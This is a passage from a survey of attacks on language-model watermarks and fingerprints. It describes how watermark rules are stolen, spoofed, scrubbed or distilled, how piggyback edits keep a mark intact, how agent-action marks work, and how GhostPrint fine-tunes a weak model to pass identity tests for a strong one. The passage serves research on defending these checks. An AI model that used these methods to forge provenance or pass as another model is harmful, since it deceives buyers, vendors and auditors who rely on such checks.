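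Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, showed that the watermark could be spoofed without its key. Their attacker knows how the watermark works but can't use the vendor's test for it, and sees only the answers that any customer would get. The researchers added the watermark to the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and attacked those. The attacker collected 30,000 answers of up to 800 tokens each, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024.

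The attacker tries to fill in only part of the table. For each sequence of three tokens in the answers, it compares how often a given token comes next with how often it does so in text from an unwatermarked model. A token that comes next at least twice as often in the answers gets the highest score. Since most sequences of three tokens are rare, this comparison alone is unreliable. But SelfHash makes each green list depend on very few tokens, so the attacker can guess which of the three preceding tokens matters and use every passage in which that token appears. Without this shortcut, the success rate fell from about 80% to below 50%.

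To write a spoofed text, the attacker runs its own model, Mistral 7B, and adds these scores to the logits, much as the vendor adds δ. The texts averaged about 450 tokens, and the researchers set the watermark test to a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. In the four main experiments, 80% to 86% of the spoofed texts passed this test and received a quality rating of at least 6.5 out of 10 from GPT-4. The success rate against the original 2023 watermark was 82% to 96%.

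The attacker pays the $42 only once and can then write as many spoofed texts as it likes. Using about 10,000 answers would have cost less and worked nearly as well. A scammer sending a thousand fraudulent laptop offers would spend a few cents per offer on spoofing the watermark.

A spoofed watermark can also appear on text that the victim model would refuse to write. The larger Llama model refused all of a set of harmful requests, while Mistral refused only 4%. Jovanović and colleagues had Mistral answer these requests with Llama's watermark, and 87% of the answers passed. Buyers who trust a model because it refuses to help with fraud could therefore see its watermark on a fraudulent offer.

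Letting buyers use the vendor's test would make the attack easier. An attacker with access can write five versions of an offer and send the one most likely to pass. Doing this raised the success rate to almost 100%. The vendor could limit how many tests each customer runs, but an attacker needs only a few for each offer.

### Why stealing the rules also helps with scrubbing

Before this attack, researchers believed that a vendor had to choose between resisting spoofing and resisting scrubbing. Using more preceding tokens makes the rules harder to learn, but it also means each edit damages the watermark more. SelfHash was thought to be hard to scrub, at least from long texts.

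Jovanović and colleagues tested watermark removal on answers of more than 1,000 tokens, which the paraphrasing program DIPPER shortened to about 900. DIPPER alone removed the SelfHash watermark from at most 3% of the texts while keeping their meaning. Subtracting the stolen scores from DIPPER's logits made it tend to avoid green tokens and raised the success rate to between 76% and 90%.

If a watermark's rules leak, it becomes easier to remove as well as easier to forge. Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate the effect on removal with a text of 1,000 green tokens, where the green and red lists are equal in size and depend on one preceding token. Someone who changes 200 tokens without knowing the lists creates about 200 red ones, because each change has an even chance of making that token red and an even chance of making the next one red. Someone who knows the lists can make both red every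 time and create 400.

A merchant who wants a buyer's trust has no reason to scrub the watermark, since that would lose the sale. A vendor that wanted its watermark to serve only as a sign of trust could therefore hash more preceding tokens and accept that people could remove it. When Jovanović and colleagues attacked a version that hashes three preceding tokens together, their spoofing success fell to between 54% and 77%, which still leaves the watermark far from safe. DIPPER alone could scrub this version in 71% to 92% of cases.

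### Training a model to write with the watermark

An attacker can also train a model to reproduce the watermark from examples. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) generated 640,000 watermarked texts of 256 tokens each with Llama 2 7B and trained a second copy of the model on them, a method called distillation. The trained copy then wrote watermarked text without the key or any special software. At the prices Jovanović and colleagues used, the training texts would have cost perhaps $300.

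They tried this on the green-list watermark and two others. Scott Aaronson's design uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every token a random number, then picks a token with both a high number and a high probability. The third watermark, by Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues, takes its random numbers from a long secret list instead of the preceding tokens. The copies learned all three watermarks when the settings noticeably distorted the model's output. A typical 200-token text from these copies scored so high that text without the watermark would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching it. Subtler settings were harder to learn and needed more examples.

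Gu and colleagues also wanted to build the watermark into the model itself, because anyone who downloads an open model can switch off watermarking software. This worked, but further training on ordinary text removed the watermark. Because of the risk of spoofing, they concluded that a watermark should be used only to detect machine-written text, not to attribute a text to a particular model. A buying agent that relied on a watermark to identify the merchant's model would be going against this advice.

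*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) made distillation work with 10,000 examples. The attacker trains a small model on the victim's watermarked answers and compares its logits with those it produced before training. Averaged over many passages, the differences due to subject matter should cancel out, leaving the watermark's bias. The attacker multiplies this bias by 4.5 and adds it to the logits of a copy of the small model that wasn't trained on the watermarked answers.

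In one experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters imitated the green-list watermark of Llama 3.1 8B in book reports. At a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%, 51% of the spoofed reports passed the watermark detector, compared with 19% for distillation alone and 65% for Llama's own reports. When a 1-billion-parameter model imitated Llama 3.2 3B, 97% of the spoofed reports passed, compared with 74% of the genuine ones. A detector that checks only for a strong watermark can therefore pass imitations more often than genuine text.

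These figures probably overstate the attack's success. Unwatermarked text from the small models passed between 1% and 9% of the time, although the threshold was meant to admit only 0.1%. The paper also gives two success rates, 85% and 64%, for what seems to be the same creative-writing test against Llama 3.1 8B.

An and colleagues also attacked SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark that chooses each token through a tournament between candidates. At least 80% of the spoofed creative writing passed the SynthID test, but at most 8% of the book reports did. The attack evidently works on more than green lists, but not yet for every type of text. The attacker's model also need not be from the same family as the victim model. Against models from OpenAI and Microsoft, the success rate was 35% to 42%.

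### Attacks that need fewer examples

Jovanović's attacker knew which version of the watermark was in use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, introduced Adaptive Stealing, an attack designed for attackers who don't know which preceding tokens the vendor uses. Three preceding tokens give eight possible combinations, from none to all three, and the attack estimates the rules separately for each. Before writing each token, it picks the estimate that best fits both the watermarked examples and the tokens the attacker's own model is likely to produce next.

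Adaptive Stealing used 10,000 watermarked texts from each of two models, OPT-2.7B and Llama 3 8B, to spoof texts of 200 tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, 36% to 48% of the spoofed texts passed as green-list text, compared with 6% to 19% for the 2024 attack under the same conditions. With 2,000 examples, Adaptive Stealing did as well as the 2024 attack did with 10,000. It did worse against SynthID (4% to 13%) and against Unbiased, a watermark that adjusts the probabilities directly (18% to 20%).

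These rates depend heavily on the conditions. The 2024 attack fell from over 80% to under 20% here, with a third as many examples and spoofed texts less than half as long. For a given share of green tokens, cutting a text from 450 tokens to 200 reduces *z* by a third. Short texts are therefore harder to spoof, although a merchant can usually write a longer description of a laptop.

*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of examples to 100. Each pairs an ordinary text of 500 tokens with a rewrite by the watermarked victim, Llama 3.1 8B. At the price per answer in Jovanović's experiment, the rewrites would cost about 14 cents. The attacker's model then practises rewriting the ordinary texts. It earns one reward for keeping the meaning and another for using words that become more likely after a reference model has seen the watermarked version. The second reward is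 larger where several words would do, so the model learns to change verbs and adjectives and to leave numbers alone. Training a 4-billion-parameter model took about an hour and a half on four graphics processors.

This model spoofed the green-list watermark in 58% of cases, counting only rewrites that kept the original meaning. Distillation reached 57% with 10,000 examples, so the advance was in needing less data. The model also spoofed three relatives of the green list (EWD, SWEET and Unigram) in 52% to 57% of cases. Two other targets, PF and PMark, were designed to leave a model's output statistically unchanged on average. The model succeeded in 62% of cases on PF, compared with 6% for distillation, and in 36% on PMark.

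The result for PF is hard to interpret. When Huang and colleagues doubled the number of examples to 200, success fell from about 61% to 25%. A model trained only on text with SWEET's watermark also passed the PF test 47% of the time. This suggests that the attack may have worked partly by producing a style of writing that the PF test accepts too readily, rather than by learning the watermark's rules. Text that passed for this reason would still deceive a buyer who relied on the test.

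### A second test for spoofed text

The ETH Zurich group that carried out the 2024 attack later looked for a way to detect it. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that an attacker knows the lists only where it has seen enough examples. The attacker can usually pick a green token after a common phrase such as "free delivery within", but has to guess after a rare one. The vendor's software has the key, so it favours green tokens equally after both.

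Spoofed text should therefore show an unusual connection between how common a phrase is and whether its last token is green. The vendor looks up how often each short sequence of tokens occurs in a large collection of web pages and computes the correlation, *S*, between that frequency and the colour of the last token. Genuine text can show a correlation too, because some common phrases leave the model no choice of ending and the watermark then has no effect. To allow for this, the vendor gives the first 25 tokens of the suspect text to its own model, has the model write a new continuation with the watermark, and computes the same correlation, *S′*, for the continuation. It then compares the two:

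$$z = \frac{S - S'}{\sqrt{1/T + 1/T'}}$$

*T* and *T′* are the lengths of the two texts, excluding the 25 shared tokens. If both are 500 tokens long, the correlations have to differ by about 0.16 before the vendor can call the text spoofed with a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly calls 1% of its own model's texts spoofed. At 3,000 tokens, a difference of about 0.07 is enough.

Gloaguen and colleagues tried this spoof test on the 2024 stealing attack and distillation, with Llama 2 7B as the victim. The table gives the share of spoofed texts that the test caught at a false positive rate of 1%. The watermark hashed one, two or three preceding tokens. The table omits distillation with three tokens because it couldn't reliably spoof that version.

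| Attack | Preceding tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Stealing | 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Stealing | 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Distillation | 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Distillation | 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The spoof test is thus very good at 3,000 tokens but unreliable at the length of a single offer. If, say, 80% of spoofed offers pass the watermark test and the spoof test catches 47% of those, about 42% of spoofed offers would pass both. The vendor can join several texts from the same source, as Gloaguen and colleagues did in their experiments, so seven offers of 450 tokens would be enough to expose most forgers. But the vendor must know that the offers come from one merchant, and a forger who uses a new name for each fraud never accumulates 3,000 tokens under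 any one name.

The papers on DITTO, Adaptive Stealing and RLSpoofer don't report results against the spoof test in their main text, though Huang and colleagues cite it. The test might well catch DITTO and Adaptive Stealing. DITTO gives more weight to phrases it has seen often, which is the unevenness the test measures, and Adaptive Stealing also relies on counts from a limited set of examples. It is harder to predict whether the test would catch RLSpoofer, because RLSpoofer doesn't build a list of phrases and green tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues don't guarantee that their test will catch any given attack, and they expect an attacker who adapts while learning the lists might avoid leaving these traces.

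### Genuine watermarks on dishonest offers

The spoof test detects gaps in an attacker's knowledge of the lists, so it can't catch someone who has stolen the vendor's key. It would also find little in a text that the vendor's own model wrote and a cheat then edited. This attack, known as piggyback spoofing, works because a watermark that is hard to remove by editing also survives a cheat's small changes. For example, the merchant could change the refund period in the 200-token offer with 90 green tokens from "30 days" to "3 days" by replacing one token. If the watermark hashes three preceding tokens, this turns at most four green tokens red, and *z* falls from 6.5 to no less than 5.9, so the offer still passes easily.

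A merchant can also use watermarked text without changing it. Anyone with an account can ask the vendor's model for a persuasive laptop offer, which will carry a genuine watermark. A merchant without an account can copy an offer that the model wrote for another shop. Unlike the signature on a web request, a green-list watermark doesn't tie the text to a sender, a recipient or a date.

If the watermark also identified the customer's account, copying would endanger the original customer, since a stranger's fraud would lead back to that account. Jovanović and colleagues point out that spoofing creates the same danger. An attacker who learned the rules for one customer's watermark could write fraudulent offers that the vendor would trace to that customer.

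## Watermarks designed to resist forgery

Piggyback spoofing can reverse a sentence's meaning as easily as it can change a number. Suppose the 200-token offer with 90 green tokens describes a used laptop and includes the sentence "The battery does need replacing." The merchant inserts "not" before "need". If the watermark hashes one preceding token, the insertion affects only "not" and "need", so at least 89 of the 201 tokens are green and *z* falls from 6.5 to 6.3 at worst. The merchant could reverse eleven sentences this way and the offer would still pass.

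Qi Pang and co-authors published this kind of attack in 2024. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a watermarked tribute to the winner of a Canadian award. The attacker changes "problem-solver" to "troublemaker" and makes similar edits throughout, which lowers the share of green words only from 95% to 85%. Editing only the second half lowers it to 92%.

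A watermark that broke at any edit would expose the inserted "not". But it would also break if the merchant corrected a typo, and anyone who wanted to hide that a machine wrote the text could remove it by adding a comma. Such a fragile mark can still assure a buyer about an offer, because an honest merchant can leave the text alone. Most vendors, however, want watermarks for tracing text such as spam back to their models. Spammers will edit the text, so most watermarks are designed to survive editing.

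### Distortion-free watermarks

Attackers learn green lists by counting which tokens are unusually common. Rohith Kuditipudi's watermark, one of the three that Gu and colleagues taught to a copied model, doesn't make any tokens noticeably more common. The vendor keeps a long secret list of random numbers and uses one to choose each token, starting each answer at a random place in the list. To someone without the list, the text has the same probabilities as ordinary output, so researchers call the watermark distortion-free. The detector uses the list to check whether the text follows it.

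*Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models* (Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover the list of secret numbers from a few samples. The researchers simplified the problem by dividing the vocabulary into two groups, so that each token became a 0 or a 1. At each position, the software compares the secret number with *q*, the probability that the model gives to one of the groups, and writes a 1 if the secret number is larger. An attacker who knows *q* can tell from a 1 when *q* is 0.5 that the secret number is above 0.5. If another text has a 0 at the same position when *q* is 0.6, the number is at most 0.6, and the attacker guesses 0.55. Each further text can narrow the range. The researchers' program works out how far each text's starting point has shifted, and it can discard a set number of texts that don't fit.

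They tried this on OPT-125M, a very small model, with a list of 256 numbers. Text written with the estimated list passed the watermark test after about 20 symbols, as did text written with the true list. When they corrupted 5% of the samples, forged text needed more than 45 symbols to pass. The test was lenient, since about one in 20 unmarked texts would also pass.

The attack is not yet practical against a commercial model. It needs the model's probabilities, which a vendor may not reveal, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens instead of two symbols. But it shows that leaving the probabilities unchanged isn't enough to protect a key that the vendor reuses.

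### A signature inside the text

Bileve, published by Tong Zhou and co-authors in 2024, embeds both a digital signature and a statistical signal in the text. Editing the text breaks the signature, but the statistical signal can survive. If the signature is valid, the buyer knows the text is unchanged. If it is invalid but the statistical signal is present, the text probably came from the vendor's model and someone edited it afterward, or a spoofer imitated the signal. The offer with the inserted "not" would produce this second result, but so would an offer in which an honest merchant had corrected the price. A cautious buyer would therefore have to treat both as unsigned.

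Signatures also take many tokens to embed. One widely used kind is 512 bits long, so at one bit per token, the signature alone needs 512 tokens, more than twice the length of the 200-token offer. Tokens with only one acceptable value, such as the digits of a model number, can't carry any of it.

### Green lists that depend on meaning

Liu and colleagues try to build a watermark that survives rewording but breaks when the meaning changes. A semantic mapping model produces a single green list from the entire text, rather than from the few tokens before each position. A language model then rewrites the text, favoring the green tokens.

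The detector derives a green list from the text being tested and counts how many of the text's tokens are on it. Rewording the text should barely change the list, so the count stays high. But the list should be different if someone has reversed the text's meaning, and the tokens the model once favoured are then green only by chance.

The method depends on how well the mapping model distinguishes paraphrases from distortions. Standard programs for comparing meanings are poor at this because their output changes little when a small edit reverses a text's sentiment. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their own model by contrastive learning, which moves the outputs for a text and its paraphrase closer together and those for a text and a distorted version further apart.

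They report that the watermark survived paraphrasing and resisted two kinds of malicious edit, reversing the sentiment and inserting hate speech. But a dishonest merchant could change a refund period from "30 days" to "3 days" without changing the offer's tone, and a mapping model trained mainly on changes of tone might miss it. The design could also make the watermark easier to steal. If texts with similar meanings have similar green lists, a thief could collect many offers for similar laptops and count which tokens appear unusually often.

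### SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text is the clearest example of a watermark in commercial use. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park et al., 2026) reports that Google DeepMind tested it on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini models. For each token, the software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, for example "fast", "light", "fast" and "quiet". It gives each word a random-looking score determined by a secret key and the preceding tokens. It then compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the higher-scoring word from each pair, and repeats this with new scores until one is left. Averaged over many keys, each word is selected about as often as it would be without the watermark. The detector uses the key to recompute the scores, which are higher on average in marked text.

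The Gemini trial compared how users rated answers with and without the watermark, so it didn't test resistance to spoofing. Of the attacks described earlier, DITTO usually succeeded in creative writing but rarely in book reports, and Adaptive Stealing rarely succeeded. The researchers installed the watermark on other models for these attacks, and Google's own version might be more or less resistant. Piggyback spoofing should work on the watermark much as it does on green lists, because the detector averages over the whole text and an inserted "not" changes the scores of only a few tokens.

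### Marks in an agent's actions

An agent that makes purchases may write very little as it searches, compares, fills in a form and pays. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a watermark in a model's text may disappear when software turns the text into such an action. An and colleagues cite a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, 82.8% of which showed outsiders only the agent's final actions. Several groups have therefore put the watermark in the agent's choice of actions.

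*Agent Guide* (2025) claims to be the first design of this type and works much like a green list. It makes an agent on a social network slightly more likely to choose certain actions, such as bookmarking a post instead of liking it. The effects of these small changes can accumulate over a long task. In one test on simulated household chores, a watermark of this kind lowered an agent's success rate from 89.5% to 78.8%.

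That test comes from Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, who wanted a mark that leaves the probabilities alone. In their example, an agent that books tickets has five possible next steps: search (40%), book (25%), pay (15%), check in (12%) and modify the booking (8%). AgentMark divides these probabilities into groups in which every option is equally likely:

| Group | Search | Book | Pay | Check in | Modify |
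|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Top four | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | – |
| Top three | 3% | 3% | 3% | – | – |
| Top two | 10% | 10% | – | – | – |
| Search only | 15% | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 40% | 25% | 15% | 12% | 8% |

A secret key selects a group, with each group's chance proportional to its total probability. The next bits of the agent's identifier, scrambled with the key, then select an option within the group. In the group of four, for example, the choice carries two bits. The watermark leaves the probability of each step unchanged, and the success rate on the household chores was 89.3%, almost the same as without it. A rival team that tested AgentMark with a smaller model found a larger drop in success, from 99% to 93% on business tasks.

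To read the identifier, a checker needs the secret key and a log of each step, including the agent's probabilities and observations. In tests with software tools, a task carried about five bits, so an eight-bit identifier, enough to tell 256 agents apart, would take roughly two tasks. The checker can still recover the identifier when some steps are missing, but when the researchers reworded the logged observations, it recovered the right bits at only 17% of the steps.

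Huang and colleagues also ran a test they call key forgery, which measured how often an unmarked log, or a log read with the wrong key, passed by accident. With eight bits more than the identifier needs, fewer than 1% passed, and with 14 or more, none passed in 1,000 trials. These are false positive rates, and the test did not include an attacker who studied marked logs and tried to write new ones. The operator also holds the key and keeps the log, so a dishonest operator could invent a correctly marked record of steps its agent never took.

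SeqWM, a design by An and colleagues, puts the watermark in the order of an agent's actions. It uses a secret key and the agent's last three actions to produce eight lists of favoured next actions. The more lists an action is on, the more likely the agent is to choose it. With the standard settings, an action on all eight lists gets about 7.4 times the weight of an action on none. Because the lists depend on recent actions rather than the step number, a missing action spoils at most four comparisons per list, and the rest of the record can still be used to detect the watermark.

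The checker needs the key and a record of the actions. It counts how often an action was on the favoured lists, then repeats the count with 1,000 random keys. If the true key scores higher than almost all the others, the record is probably marked. SeqWM passed this test at a 1% false positive rate with all three models and all three sets of tasks, but it needed long records. The score predicted for one set implies at least 386 actions, and each task in that set allowed at most six, so the record must have covered at least 65 tasks. When a buying agent meets a merchant for the first time, far fewer actions are available to check.

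The SeqWM paper shares three of its four authors with the paper that introduced the DITTO spoofing attack, but it tests only removal, by deleting up to half of the actions at random. It leaves attackers who adapt to the design for later work. Such attackers are a concern because an agent has far fewer actions than a language model has tokens. By the formula that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used for green lists, an attacker needs about 6 billion billion tokens to build a complete table for a watermark that depends on the three preceding tokens. For an agent that chooses among ten actions, the same formula gives 10,000 actions. An attacker who can watch the agent for long enough might build the table by counting which actions follow which.

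*LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks an agent's behaviour only when a request contains a valid secret code. The design is for an owner who suspects that another company is reselling the owner's agent under a different name. The owner sends the suspected service a normal-looking request, such as a flight booking, and hides the code in details like the budget and the date. The code is a message authentication code (MAC), a short value computed from the request and a secret key. The agent's software checks every request for a valid code. If it finds one, the agent carries out a sequence of steps that spells out the owner's copyright message.

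With 64 possible steps, each step carries six bits, so three copies of a 13-letter message take 52 steps. None of 10,000 ordinary requests triggered the sequence. The owner could still read the message when the reseller showed only the first 35% of the steps. When the reseller replaced 10% of the steps at random, the owner recovered the message 88% of the time, and when the reseller replaced 20%, recovery fell to 34%.

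Only someone with the owner's secret keys can check the mark. Zou and colleagues prove that an attacker without the key that governs the steps has almost no chance of inventing a valid sequence for a new request, but they didn't test forgery experimentally. The proof doesn't cover attackers who replay an old sequence or steal the keys, and the working agent has to store the keys it uses to make the mark.

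A merchant who wants to pass as a user of a trusted agent can fake the mark more easily by subscribing to that agent and forwarding customers' questions to it. The mark then appears whenever the owner checks for it, while the merchant's own program handles the money. LoRo-Mark is meant to expose such forwarding as infringement, but the mark would deceive a buyer who took it as a reason to trust the merchant.

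### Who can run the detector

Like the green list, AgentMark, SeqWM, LoRo-Mark and SynthID-Text use the same secret to make and check a mark. The vendor therefore has to run every check itself, and two strangers can't check each other without the vendor. To check marks in actions, the vendor also needs someone to send it a record of what the merchant's agent did. The merchant may not want to disclose that record and can falsify it.

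The vendor could open its detector to everyone, but forgers would use it too. If the detector reports a score for any text, a forger can replace one word with a synonym, test the offer again, and keep the change if the score rises. An ordinary 200-token offer has about 50 green tokens and needs 75 to pass. If one replacement in four turns a red token green, he needs roughly 100 tests to gain the missing 25, ignoring the effect of each change on the next token. Someone trying to remove the watermark could also use the detector to check when he has edited enough.

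Publishing the detector's code and key would reveal even more. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a watermark into the weights of open models, which anyone can download, but keeps the detector private. The detector is a small neural network that scores each token based on the words before it. During training, the researchers add the same scores to a model's logits to produce the watermark, so anyone who had the network could add the watermark to text from a different model.

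A signature of the kind Bileve uses avoids this problem, because the public key can check a signature but can't make one. The vendor can publish the key, so a merchant's customers can check an offer themselves. The detector still helps someone who wants to remove the signature, because it shows whether a text carries a valid one, but a single edit is enough to break it. When two agents exchange messages through software, however, attaching the signature to the message is much simpler than hiding it in the text. An attached signature works for an offer of any length and doesn't affect the choice of words. Hiding the signature is useful mainly when people copy the text without the attachment.

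## Identifying a model by its answers, and a weak model that passed for a strong one

A watermark or signature exists only if the vendor adds one, but a tester can look for a model's natural fingerprint without the vendor's help. Researchers call this black-box fingerprinting because the tester can't see inside the model and only sends questions and reads the replies, as any customer can.

In the laptop purchase, the buyer might want such a test to check the merchant's claim that its sales agent runs on a model that auditors have approved. The operator of the buying agent might want to test its own supplier, since a company that sells access to an expensive model can save money by serving a cheaper one under the same name.

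### Three ways to test a model

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4 and SOLAR-10.7B identified itself as GPT-3. Such errors usually occur because developers have trained one model on another's answers. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt.

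LLMmap, a tool by Pasquini and colleagues, can use even false answers to identify a model, as long as each model tends to give its own distinctive ones. A good probe is a question that different models answer differently but that any one model answers similarly whatever its instructions. Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 candidates, including questions about who created the model and whether racism is wrong, greetings that mix several languages, and requests that a model ought to refuse. A search program then picked the eight that worked best together.

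To identify a model, LLMmap sends it the eight probes. Existing software turns each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network uses these lists to name one of 42 models. The researchers trained the network on answers from each model in 75 configurations, which varied the system prompt, the randomness of the answers, and whether the application gave the model documents to read or told it to reason step by step. In configurations that the network hadn't seen, it named the right model 95.3% of the time with eight probes and about 90% of the time with three. It did worst on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mostly because it confused that model with closely related ones, such as a fine-tuned version from another company.

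These figures assume that the model is one of the 42. A second version of LLMmap looks for the nearest match in a database of model fingerprints, so a tester can add new models without retraining the network. It identified models that were in the database but not in the training data 81% of the time. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) gave LLMmap the harder task of tracing suspect models to the models they came from. LLMmap's top match was right in 5 of 22 cases. A merchant who fine-tunes a well-regarded model for sales work might therefore fail the test even after naming that model truthfully.

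*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, describes a test for a narrower question, whether two sets of answers come from the same model. The customer sends the same prompts repeatedly to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. The test lines up the answers in pairs and counts the positions at which their characters differ. It then computes

$$D = 2\,d(P,Q) - d(P,P) - d(Q,Q),$$

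where $d(P,Q)$ is the average count for a trusted answer and an answer from the service, and $d(P,P)$ and $d(Q,Q)$ are the averages for two answers from the same source. If both sources run the same model, *D* should be close to zero. To find out how large *D* can get by chance, the test shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recomputes it, perhaps 100 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a *D* as large as the real one, the test rejects the service. It will therefore also reject about 5% of honest services.

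*DiFR* (2025) notes that this test needs only text from the service. It also describes a related test, the rank-based uniformity test, for customers who can run the claimed model themselves. They generate about 100 answers with their own copy for each answer from the service, then rank them all by the probabilities their copy assigns. If the service is running the claimed model, its answers should be equally likely to fall at any rank.

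The third approach classifies models by their natural style. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) tried a version called LLM-idiosyncrasies in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*. They took 10,000 ordinary questions from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a small and a large model from the same family answer them. They trained a classifier to tell the two models apart from a single answer. On new questions, it recognised the large model about 99% of the time for Google's Gemma 1.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2, and mistook the small model for the large one about 7% of the time. With Microsoft's Phi-3, it recognised the large model only 77% of the time and mistook the small model for the large one 29% of the time.

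### How GhostPrint works

Zhang and colleagues mainly study an attack they call GhostPrint, which targets all three tests. In it, a supplier charges for a strong model but serves a weak one that has been fine-tuned to pass for it.

The supplier first collects questions of the kind the test uses, along with the strong model's answers, and trains the weak model to give those answers. During this training, the supplier can also push the weak model's next-token probabilities towards those of a reference model to try to preserve its ordinary ability. The reference can be either the strong model or an untouched copy of the weak one.

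The supplier can then build its own copy of the fingerprint test. The weak model writes eight answers to each question, and the supplier keeps the one that its copy of the test rates closest to the strong model. It then trains the weak model on the kept answers, so the model learns to favour the answers it would naturally write that already score well on the test.

This training changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The supplier needs few examples. The researchers used 640 probes to attack LLMmap and about 8,000 ordinary questions to attack the other two tests. At the price per answer in Jovanović and colleagues' watermark experiment, the strong model's answers would cost about $1 for the probes and $11 for the questions. Training goes through the answers twice, which probably takes only hours on one graphics processor for models this small.

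### Why a small model can pass

Three mathematical results in the paper explain why this might work. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A matrix's rank is the number of independent patterns in its input that it can respond to. Suppose a matrix in the strong model has rank 100, its counterpart in the weak model has rank 60, and the adapter adds at most 16. The adapted matrix then has rank 76 at most, so it misses at least 24 of the patterns. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting error. However the supplier trains the adapter, the two matrices will give noticeably different outputs for some inputs, so the weak model can't match the strong one everywhere.

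The other two results are upper bounds on the error and favour the supplier. First, if the test's questions differ from one another in only 16 independent ways, a rank-16 adapter can cover all of them, so the best one makes no error on those questions. Second, if the classifier responds to no more than 16 patterns in the model's output, the adapter can match those patterns exactly, and the classifier won't detect any remaining differences.

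These proofs are about a single matrix. A real model passes its data through dozens of layers, with steps between them that the proofs leave out, and training is not guaranteed to find the best adapter. But the proofs suggest that a tester should ask more varied questions and use a more capable classifier.

### How often the imitations passed

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three pairs of open models, each with a small model and a large one. The pairs were Gemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen2 with 1.5 and 7 billion, and Phi-3 with 3.8 and 14 billion. The table shows how often each test accepted a model as the large one.

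| Family | Test | Small model, untouched | Small model, after GhostPrint | Genuine large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 | LLMmap | 12% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemma 1.1 | Style | 7% | 59% | 99% |
| Gemma 1.1 | Model Equality Testing | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | LLMmap | 4% | 76% | 81% |
| Qwen2 | Style | 7% | 71% | 99% |
| Qwen2 | Model Equality Testing | 33% | 40% | 97% |
| Phi-3 | LLMmap | 6% | 80% | 91% |
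| Phi-3 | Style | 29% | 64% | 77% |
| Phi-3 | Model Equality Testing | 43% | 60% | 97% |

The fine-tuned models lost little of their ordinary ability. On three standard exams, the largest drop was 2.4 percentage points, and some scores rose slightly. But a customer who paid for the large Gemma and received the fine-tuned small one would get a much weaker model. The large Gemma solved 50% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the small one solved 11% before the attack and 9% after it. The fine-tuned small model nevertheless passed LLMmap slightly more often than the genuine large one.

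The LLMmap result is the most serious. Each of these checks used one probe, whereas Pasquini and colleagues used eight. But more probes of the same kind might not help much when an imitation passes almost as often as the real model.

Asking several questions should make the style test much more reliable. A customer could ask 20 ordinary questions and accept the service only if at least 18 answers pass. If the answers are independent, the customer would accept the genuine large Gemma almost always, the imitation of Gemma about 0.2% of the time, and the imitation of Qwen2 about 5% of the time. Phi-3 would require many more questions, because the genuine model would average only about 15 passes in 20 and the imitation about 13.

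The figures for Model Equality Testing are weak evidence about the attack because the test was too small to work properly. It used ten answers to a single prompt and accepted the untouched small Phi-3 43% of the time. Each figure also comes from only 30 trials, so the rise from 33% to 40% for Qwen2 amounts to two more passes. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) gives the test's usual size as ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that the test rejected all the imitations when they used 20 answers to each of 50 prompts, although their appendix also gives an average result for one Phi-3 imitation that would count as a narrow pass.

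They consider 1,000 answers impractical for frequent checks. But at the price used above, the answers would cost about $1.40, which the operator of a buying agent can easily afford to check a supplier it uses every day. It is harder for a buyer to check a merchant's agent, which may well stop replying long before the thousandth question.

### What the supplier has to know

Zhang and colleagues assume that the supplier knows what kind of question the test uses and how its classifier works, but not the exact questions. They justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. They also argue that a test has to be public if customers are to trust it.

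Their results show how much it helps a supplier to know which questions each test uses. For each pair of models, they trained six adapters, three on LLMmap's probes and three on ordinary questions, and the table reports whichever did best on each test. The adapters trained on ordinary questions passed LLMmap between 0% and 35% of the time, compared with 74% to 95% for those trained on its probes. A supplier who expected the wrong kind of question would therefore usually fail LLMmap. The style test doesn't offer the same protection. One of the Qwen2 adapters trained on LLMmap's probes passed it 71% of the time, more often than any of those trained on the ordinary questions that the style test uses.

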